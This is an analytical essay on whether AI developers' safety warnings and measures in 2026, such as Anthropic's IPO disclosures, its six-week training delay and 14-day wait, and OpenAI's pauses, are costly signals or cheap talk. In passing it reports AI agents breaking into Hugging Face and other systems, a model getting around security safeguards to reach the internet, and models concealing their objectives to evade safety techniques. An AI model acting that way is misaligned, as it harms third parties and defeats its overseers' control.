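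Staff can also press for change without leaving. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two restrictions. In July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, AI company staff signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories give up less than people who resign, because they keep their jobs and shares, although public criticism may still harm their careers. Two months after the second letter, Amodei called for slower progress in an essay with almost the same title. He had good reason to listen to his staff, but the timing and title do not prove that the letter changed his mind.

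### The share offering

Anthropic raised a record sum in its IPO, but there is little sign that investors bought shares because of safety. On 18 November the company priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. It sold about 956 million new shares, and its founders sold more than 23 million of their own, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company. The banks managing the sale later bought additional shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion.

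AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC also agreed to invest $26 billion privately. They make chips or sell cloud computing, so they can profit from Anthropic's spending as well as from its shares. Index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, the analytics firm Intropic estimates. These funds buy whatever shares an index contains, whether or not the company is careful.

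Analysts quoted in the press mostly discussed growth and price. Andrew Rocco of the research firm Zacks told WGCU that no company had grown so fast while becoming so dominant. Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX, which tracks new listings, told Khaleej Times that some buyers might simply fear missing a rare opportunity. When the shares fell, The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* listed three main risks: sales by insiders, cheaper models that anyone can download, and slower construction of data centres. Competition from cheaper models would worry investors less if customers placed a high value on Anthropic's safety reputation.

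Expectations of Anthropic's valuation before the listing had also followed financial news. In early October prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after it briefed them on its finances. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, they talked of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

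Investors accepted a company whose founders and trust can put safety ahead of profit. They paid about 40 times its sales over the previous year, so they evidently did not expect that arrangement to cost them much. They may have tolerated the safety mission without valuing it. Amodei and his six co-founders had more at stake than almost anyone, since they owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

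### The share price and the training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and its shares closed 15.9% higher. The price had moved by similar amounts on days with no such announcement, so the delay may not explain the rise. If it does, investors may have seen the delay as a sign of careful management or as a way to avoid a costly accident.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Measured |
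|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer price |
| 19 November | $111.50 | First trade |
| 19 November | $97.17 | Close |
| 20 November | $87.28 | During trading |
| 24 November | $82.78 | During trading |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest point of the day |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Close |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Close |
| 3 December | $122.18 | Record, during trading |

Anthropic's shares fell by about 10% on 20 November, during a wider sell-off of technology shares. In The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), Robert Pavlik, a portfolio manager at Dakota Wealth, said that investors distrusted the market rather than the company. The shares rose by about 11% on Friday 27 November, before anyone outside Anthropic could have read Amodei's essay.

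Other news could explain Monday's increase. The shares were up more than 3% before the market opened, which EconoTimes linked to their joining a major MSCI index the next day. Funds that track an index usually buy shortly before a change takes effect. Within 20 minutes of the opening, they were up almost 9%. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report published at that point, attributed the increase to rumours of strong November revenue and a favourable estimate by the analyst Jeff Pu, and did not mention the delay.

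Investor sites disagreed about the essay's effect. The German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) called it the trigger but said nobody could prove this, because the shares had already been recovering for several days. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automatically written alert, classed the delay as bad news and the MSCI change and revenue estimate as good news. Shares in several cybersecurity companies also rose 8% to 12% that day. Investors may have expected more spending on security after Amodei's warnings, or they may have been buying technology shares generally.

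Anthropic's share price can show little about the effect of a six-week delay, as a rough calculation illustrates. The company's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, so six weeks of revenue would be about $9 billion. Even if the delay had cost Anthropic all of that, the loss would have been less than 1% of the roughly $1.2 trillion the company was worth before the announcement, and it was still selling its existing models. Daily price movements of 10% or more would hide a gain or loss of 1%. The delay could cost far more if it allowed a rival to take the lead for good, but investors could not have known that on the day.

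CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that the shares kept rising and reached a record on 3 December. Four days of trading cannot show that investors approved of the delay, but they make it unlikely that investors saw it as a disaster. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly at the time.

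## Why developers describe the same risks differently

Anthropic kept most of its customers and investors while its chief executive warned about AI. Their tolerance allows a company to give such warnings without serious harm to its business, but it does not explain why a company would give them, or why the heads of rival companies, who work with similar systems, describe the dangers so differently.

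### Six companies and their messages

Anthropic presents AI as a possible catastrophe and itself as a careful builder. Nolan reported that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The Associated Press, in an article in Boston 25 News, called this mixture of enormous risk and enormous potential "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point. This message suits a company whose business customers may have to justify their choice of supplier.

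OpenAI puts more weight on broad access. In an October 2026 interview with Politico's newsletter Decoded, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks*. He also said he did not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν (OpenAI) στο POLITICO*. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), so rules on who may use a model would probably hurt OpenAI more than a company that sells mainly to businesses.

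Google DeepMind, like OpenAI and Anthropic, supports common standards and outside evaluation, according to *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), a Korean article that compares the companies' positions with their business interests. In 2023, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and Amodei also signed it (Platformer, *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*). Alphabet can afford shared standards more easily than its two rivals, because its advertising business would keep earning money if extra testing delayed its models.

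Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to make AI safe. He does not object to independent evaluation, but he opposes a common pace and set of rules for the whole industry. Meta wants other companies to build on AI models it shares openly, and there is a worry that rules on new models would favour rich companies that keep theirs closed. Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for harms that customers notice or victims can trace to a company. It is weaker when an unknown person carries out an attack using a model anyone can download, since no customer suffers and the victim may have nobody to sue.

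In 2014, Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, compared building AI to summoning a demon. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but he distrusts a joint oversight body that the largest developers would lead. Both positions suit a company that wants to catch up, since a slower pace would give it time, while rules written by its rivals might hold it back. Musk co-founded OpenAI and is now suing it, which gives him another reason to oppose letting OpenAI write the rules.

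Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is wary of a uniform slowdown, which could reduce orders for Nvidia's chips. Meta is a major Nvidia customer.

Developers' interests conflict most directly over open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported Amodei's argument that after such a release the developer can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models value this lack of control because it means no single company can decide who uses them. Open models also threaten Anthropic's sales. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* put them only about four months behind closed models in performance, and reported that they handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers,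 in August, up from 13% in April. Restricting open models would therefore ease the pressure on Anthropic's prices. Amodei's technical point is still correct, because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

OpenAI has released two open-weight models, which fits its message of broad access. But it told Axios that it wants open models to exist within a national framework, and it has not explained how that would work. For OpenAI, broad access mostly means people can use its own service.

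### Altman's dispute with Anthropic

Altman told Politico that there was "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation. He said some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory in San Francisco should hold it, prevent anything bad from happening and hand out the benefits. He called this a completely unacceptable trade-off, even if it ended major hacks and scams, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with the technology. According to Huxiu, he wants limits and testing requirements only for frontier models, and opposes licences for models one or two generations behind, even if some bad things happen as a result.

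An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's regulatory proposals apply only to the most advanced models. The company also pointed to an exchange from August. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world (Fortune, 2026). Amodei answered that Anthropic tries very hard to write proposals that slow down the developers of the most advanced models and favour their smaller competitors.

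OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want rules that apply only to frontier AI. Altman attributed the single-laboratory view to unnamed people, and the rules Amodei has proposed would also apply to Anthropic. Reporter.gr noted that the two companies' policies had grown closer in the months before the interview, as OpenAI came to favour stricter rules. Their remaining disagreement is about how much ordinary misuse society should tolerate for the sake of wide access.

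Altman has a commercial reason to make that disagreement sound large. If two companies ask for the same rules and report similar dangers, customers cannot choose between them on those grounds. By emphasising freedom, Altman can compete on taste rather than quality, appealing to people who dislike Anthropic's caution without claiming that OpenAI is safer. He has also criticised people who are so nervous about AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which SiliconANGLE took as a reference to Amodei. But Altman also said he worried that AI could escape human control.

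Amodei and Altman had already disagreed about jobs in 2025, when Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Altman replied that such forecasts ignore how slowly society changes, and that entry-level workers might benefit most, according to eWeek's *Altman Calls Microsoft Partnership 'Wonderfully Good,' Criticizes NYT's Data Demand*. Each forecast could help the forecaster's business. Amodei's could interest companies that might replace junior staff with Claude, and Altman's could reassure people who use ChatGPT at work that it will help their careers. But employment data will eventually show which forecast was closer.

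### What a fit with interest can show

A message that suits a company may still be sincere. Anthropic's founders already feared careless AI development when they left OpenAI, and they then built a business around that fear. A business can also shape what people believe. Someone who earns a living from broad access hears about its benefits every day and may become sincerely biased toward it. Whether Altman or Amodei believes what he says therefore doesn't settle whether he is right.

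A person's statements about risk are better evidence of sincerity if they were made before the person had a commercial reason to make them. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He co-founded OpenAI ten months later. He had no AI model to advertise when he wrote the post, though the post may have helped him attract people who shared his fear.

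Statements that could harm the speaker's interests are also informative. According to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*, Amodei kept criticising President Trump's AI policy in 2025, at times against the suggestions of his own policy advisers, even though Anthropic risked losing government contracts worth billions of dollars. Part of that risk came from things other than his views on AI, as he had also urged friends to vote for Trump's opponent and dropped a law firm that reached a settlement with the president.

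In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He based this on years of listening to companies, so outsiders can't check it. He also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were truly worried but called the company's mission hypocritical. Shapira's objection, which would apply even if all of Anthropic's warnings were sincere, was that a company so concerned about safety makes building AI look acceptable for everyone when it builds AI anyway.

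### Five reasons to warn about one's own product

The simplest explanation for a warning is that the company's leaders believe it. If they do, one would expect them to have given it before they had anything to sell, and to repeat it when doing so loses them money or political favour. One would also expect them to report facts that make their own models look bad, and their companies' conduct to change along with their words.

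A warning can also advertise a model's abilities. A model that can break into a well-defended server can probably write good software too, so calling it too dangerous to release is a memorable way to say that it is powerful. Altman combined a warning with a sales message shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported that he asked people to take the company's word that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon, and said the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". If advertising is the motive, warnings should cluster around product launches and focus on impressive dangers rather than dull faults, such as made-up answers.

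Recruiting is a third possible motive, since researchers who fear the technology may prefer an employer who shares that fear. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to share its employees' values because it wants to keep those employees. A company with this motive would aim its warnings at researchers and keep issuing them even if they annoyed customers and politicians. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a parody of an AI company's prospectus, joked that employees might leave if the company stopped them from frightening the public.

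David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, offered a fourth explanation in October 2025, when he accused Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry's interest at the public's expense. In Sacks's account, Anthropic frightens legislators into passing rules that burden its competitors more than itself. If he is right, Anthropic's warnings should come with specific requests for laws, and it should support a proposed rule less if the rule would hurt it more than its rivals. Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying roughly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's doubled to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures that 정 cites. Those sums show that the companies care about legislation, but not whether they lobbied for or against stricter rules.

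Finally, a warning can protect a company in court, because investors who knew about a danger have a weaker claim that the company misled them. Warnings written for this purpose should appear in legal documents, cover every danger a lawyer can think of, including mundane ones, and state that something "could" happen without giving its likelihood. A lawyer would be much less comfortable with a chief executive publishing predictions of disaster by a particular date.

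These motives can coexist, even in one person. A single announcement rarely shows which mattered most, but some details fit one explanation much better than the others.

### GPT-2, Mythos Preview and Astra

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. It published only a small version because people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. By August two graduates had built their own copy, so the delay could not have kept determined users from the technology for long.

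OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so its warning about GPT-2 was probably not meant to attract customers. It did need researchers and money, and the publicity may have helped it get both in the months before Microsoft invested. The staged release is also consistent with sincere concern, because OpenAI looked for misuse between stages and released the full model after finding little. In hindsight the concern was exaggerated, but it could still have been sincere.

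Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later co-founded Anthropic and was still writing about the dangers of AI in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* presents this continuity as suspicious. But Clark has given similar warnings for seven years at two employers, so he probably believes them, even if he has also learned how much attention they attract.

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had much more obvious commercial value. Anthropic described the model as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave only selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". He accused Anthropic of using a frightening story to make its product sound impressive, and said the same fear would bring in customers who wanted protection. Altman ran Anthropic's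 closest rival, so he had his own interest in making this accusation.

Part of the charge is plausible. The danger Anthropic described came from skill with code, which many of its customers pay for, and the organisations that received access could become large buyers. But the danger proved real. Within months, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

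Amodei has since defended Anthropic's record against the advocate Nathan Calvin, who had published a list of actions that seemed to contradict the company's principles. Amodei replied with his own list, which included delaying Mythos, filtering biological information very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that Anthropic had lost a great deal by these choices, but thought that other legitimate considerations had left it little choice in several cases. For example, a shortage of computing power would limit how many customers any company could serve with a new model, whatever it believed about the danger.

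The company's security was also weaker than its warnings implied. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement by using a contractor's access at an outside supplier. The lapse is slight evidence against the company's sincerity, since a company that believes its model is dangerous should guard it closely. But a company that only wanted publicity would also have wanted to avoid the embarrassment, so the lapse is stronger evidence against its competence.

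If Anthropic meant the announcement to bring rules that would hurt its rivals, it did not succeed at first. The June export controls restricted Anthropic's own models. This does not rule out the motive, since the plan may have failed, but it shows that a company cannot control whom a frightened government regulates.

OpenAI made a similar announcement on 1 September, five months after Mythos, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Astra was its first model to reach that level, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. The 2025 version of the framework applied the rating to a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It also required safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

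Customers could read Astra's "Critical" rating as proof that the model is powerful, and Altman was promoting even stronger models that same week. His criticism of Mythos also applies to Astra, since OpenAI too announced that its model was dangerous and limited access to it. But unlike a slogan, the rating gave OpenAI extra obligations under its own rules. OpenAI also had a defensive reason to be strict, because after the Hugging Face break-in it would have struggled to justify a lower rating if Astra had done something similar.

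OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as advertising. Altman told Politico that the model had failed an internal evaluation of alignment, meaning whether it reliably does what its developers intend. Customers want a model that stays within its instructions, so he was admitting a defect, and OpenAI had no new product to promote with the admission. Either sincere caution or fear of the damage from another break-in would explain the decision.

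Companies gain less from discussing their past failures than from discussing future dangers, so their accounts of those failures are a stricter test. After disclosing Claude's break-ins in July, Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests and not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals. Calvin included the letter in his list, and Anthropic later retreated from this explanation. The explanation it first gave Congress was milder than the one it gave investors in October, when, according to Hindustan Times, it cited the same kind of incident as an example of how AI's autonomy can lead to unintended results.

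### What Anthropic told investors

Developers face little legal risk for what they say in essays and interviews, but more for what they say in a prospectus. Under US law, investors can sue a company over a false statement or misleading omission in the document that registers its shares, usually without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a company can also be liable for stating an opinion in that document that it does not hold. Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that frontier companies "must invest in safety and alignment" therefore carries more weight than the same words in a speech, though it is so general that an investor would find it hard to prove false.

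The law generally gives companies more reason to include a warning than to leave it out, because a company may have to compensate its investors if it omits a real danger but usually pays nothing for including an unlikely one. The 93 pages on risk in Anthropic's filing of 26 October show that its lawyers thought investors should know about those dangers, not that the company considers each of them likely.

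The passage on existential risk is also more guarded than Amodei's public remarks. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that some people "within our organization" share the concern, whereas Amodei has given his own numerical estimate of the risk. TheZvi objected that the company mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice". Legal caution could explain the wording, as could a wish to reassure investors before a record share sale.

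Other passages make Anthropic's products look worse. Nolan reported that, according to the company, its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warned that this might make their alignment harder to measure. It also said that Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect it. These statements undermine Anthropic's main sales message, that it can build AI carefully, so sincere concern and legal caution both explain them much better than advertising does.

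Anthropic also warned investors about less dramatic risks. It said that regular use of its product could affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways that researchers do not yet fully understand, and that risks to children may be especially acute. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* connected these warnings to another part of the filing, in which Anthropic describes individual users as a way to win business customers, because people who like Claude recommend it at work. The company therefore depends commercially on users whom it may be harming in ways nobody has measured. A lawyer would insist on listing such risks, even though they don't make a model sound powerful or create much pressure for rules on frontier training.

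Anthropic's public essays and its prospectus take largely the same position on slowing down without its competitors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the prospectus. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, in which Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They proposed a global agreement and a way to verify that competitors were respecting it, according to To Vima. Anthropic would pause only if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. In October the company told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with competitors that do not adopt similar limits. TheZvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if its competitors did not, but would slow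 down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

That reading held for five weeks, until 30 November, when Amodei announced a training delay that did not depend on any rival doing the same. As a short experiment, the delay does not contradict the filing outright, but it went further than investors had reason to expect.

The two kinds of document differ most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. In the June essay, the prospect of this was the main reason to want a way to slow down. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reported. But TheZvi also found in the prospectus a business plan that depends on achieving self-improvement, and a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told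 CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Anthropic's leaders can sincerely fear a race and still believe that the company must not lose it, but the practical message to investors was that Anthropic intended to keep racing.

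## How to tell a binding safety commitment from a claim

A careless developer can publish the same essay about caution as a careful one. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A developer has good reason to be honest with customers about a bug that both sides want fixed. It has less reason to be honest about how carefully it trains its models, because it gains if outsiders think it is careful even when it isn't.

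Job candidates may also make claims that commit them to nothing. Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then nearly always take more interest in the practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that some candidates mention the practice only to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would give the other companies a false impression of what attracts staff.

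A costly signal is an action that reveals what a company is like, because a different kind of company would lose too much by taking it. A binding commitment limits what a company can do later, because breaking it requires someone else's consent or brings a penalty larger than the gain. An action can be one without being the other. For example, a company that destroys a valuable but dangerous model sends a costly signal, but it can still train another. Letting an auditor block releases is a binding commitment, even if it reveals little about a company that agreed only because a large customer insisted.

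By this standard, OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026 is mostly a claim rather than a binding commitment. The company said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that the statement includes no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. OpenAI also promised in the statement to regularly publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That promise is easier to check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. But outsiders will at least notice if OpenAI stops publishing it.

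### When a signal separates careful firms from careless ones

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify able workers before hiring them. In his model, education is easier for able workers, so a degree can be worth the effort only for them. Employers can then rely on a degree as a sign of ability, even if the worker learned nothing useful while earning it.

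In the same way, a safety measure separates careful developers from careless ones only if it costs a careful firm less than the reward for adopting it and costs a careless firm more. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 to either firm, in sales, recruits and goodwill. If a measure costs the careful firm 6 and the careless firm 14, the careful firm gains 4 by adopting it and the careless firm would lose 4. Only the careful firm adopts it, so outsiders can tell the two apart. If the costs are 6 and 8, the careless firm also gains 2 by adopting the measure. Both firms then adopt it, and outsiders can't tell which one is careful, even though the measure was costly for both.

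A larger reward can also make a signal less reliable. If the signal costs a careful company 6 and a careless one 14, a reward of 15 makes it worthwhile for the careless company to copy it. So as a reputation for safety becomes more valuable, a careful company has to do more to prove that it deserves one. For a company worth over a trillion dollars, even a slightly better reputation could justify an expensive signal.

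Spence's condition suggests two tests of any safety measure. The first is how much the company lost by adopting it, beyond what it would have lost anyway. The second is whether a careless company would have lost more. A third test is whether outsiders can check that the company did what it said, since they cannot sensibly reward what they cannot see. The last is who can reverse the measure, because a promise does not bind a company that can cancel it on its own.

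Amodei's decision to withhold an early version of Claude in 2022 shows why the first test is difficult. Anthropic finished training the chatbot that summer and kept it for more testing, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money. (Salesforce, whose chief executive co-owns TIME, has invested in Anthropic.) But few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so valuable. The decision shows that Anthropic was willing to accept the loss it expected, which may have been much smaller than the actual loss.

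Some people think early promises should be open to revision. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared safety frameworks to the first version of a software product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He argued that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, and that premature rules might be badly designed. Critics should therefore look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, but his argument applies to every developer. However, a company that is free to revise its promises can also do so when keeping them becomes expensive, as Anthropic's critics say it did when it dropped its pause pledge.

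### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of development, in which a language model learns from a very large dataset. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and protection for the model's weights than it had at the time, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

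Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But UA.News reported that he admitted in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for part of the delay, though by no means all of it. Anthropic also had new products to sell, since it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

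Other steps may have required Anthropic to give up more. The company paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one of them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Diario TI reported that dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were to follow, including leaders of capabilities research. Engineers who are fixing security problems are not making Claude more capable. The transfers are also difficult to fake, because the staff know what they are working on.

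A delay meets Spence's condition less well. Losing six weeks of progress would hurt a careless company about as much as a careful one, though the careful company loses less overall because it values the extra time for safety work. But a company that was not ready to start loses almost nothing by delaying. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduced a post accusing Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the failure as moral restraint. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now use its computers for the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Neither the post nor the reader offered evidence, but outsiders cannot rule out either explanation.

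Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. Its model weights are among its most valuable assets, and a thief who copied them could offer the same model without paying to train it. According to Freedom Bunker, the October prospectus described the delay as a way to strengthen protection against theft. Better security would also protect the public from criminals who might otherwise steal the model, so the commercial motive is compatible with a safety motive.

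Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or would see when pretraining began. It still believed that Anthropic had moved something, because the company had told investors in October that it had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The October disclosure makes the delay more credible, but it also means that Amodei was not announcing a new sacrifice on 30 November. Another of StanislavKrym's readers expected a whistleblower to come forward if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. A whistleblower could plausibly expose false dates, since many employees must know the real ones, but is less likely to expose a false motive, since only a few people may know the real one.

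Anthropic alone decides when to start, and Amodei set no public standard for how much safety progress would be enough to end the delay in January. A longer delay would be a stronger signal, particularly if a rival had released a better model in the meantime, because it would be less likely to be the result of a missed deadline and more likely to drive customers away.

### The 14-day wait

Under its second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research intended to make future models more capable. During that time, it may still use the model for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei compared such a waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

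How much Anthropic gives up by following the rule depends on how much slower research becomes without the new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates this using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both are shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September pacing might gain. These are rough estimates from a single speculative model, but they suggest that Anthropic gives up little by following the rule, which makes it a weak signal.

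The rule restricts something valuable. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. A developer that relied less on AI for its research would lose less from the 14-day wait, whether or not it was careful.

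Compliance is hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches noted that Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will monitor the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the records. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. Research that makes a model better at following instructions could qualify, and it would also make the model better at programming.

METR's work shows how much an outside evaluator can contribute when a developer grants access. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. The researchers could publish their main conclusions and say whether Anthropic had removed evidence that mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic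 risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for assessing the acceleration of R&D, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

Even with those redactions, giving METR access to internal data fits Spence's condition better than the delay or the 14-day wait. Such access is riskier for a careless developer than for a careful one, because evaluators are more likely to find and report something embarrassing.

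Anthropic can shorten or drop the 14-day wait at any time, and Amodei called it an experiment. He wrote in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which applies to Anthropic's rule too.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI paused or delayed model training several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its newest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

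These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, but it had strong reasons to stop whatever its values. A company that kept training after its agents had attacked someone else's servers would risk lawsuits, investigations and a second attack. Suppose pausing means a loss of 6 for a careful firm and 8 for a careless one, while continuing means an expected loss of 9 for either. Both will pause, even if nobody rewards them for it. The pauses show that OpenAI responded to danger, but not whether it would have stopped without an incident.

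OpenAI's reasons for stopping are easier to confirm than Anthropic's, since Hugging Face had detected the July break-in on its own. But OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of its character, because a known incident forced them. Anthropic's delay would be stronger evidence if outsiders could be sure it was voluntary.

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had already trained the model, paid most of the cost and planned an October release, so it gave up sales. The loss was smaller than it might have been, because OpenAI had unveiled another model, GPT-6 Sol, less than a week earlier. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back Astra, which had failed an internal alignment test. Releasing it could have hurt the company's reputation, so a company that cared little about safety might have made the same choice.

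The decision became public through a *Wall Street Journal* report, so OpenAI does not appear to have staged it for publicity. But outsiders have not tested the model, and OpenAI can release it or a successor when it decides the problem is solved.

### Who can overrule the managers

A company's legal structure can bind its managers more firmly than an essay can, if someone has the power and the will to enforce it. Anthropic warned investors that balancing profit against its purpose as a public benefit corporation could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares as a result.

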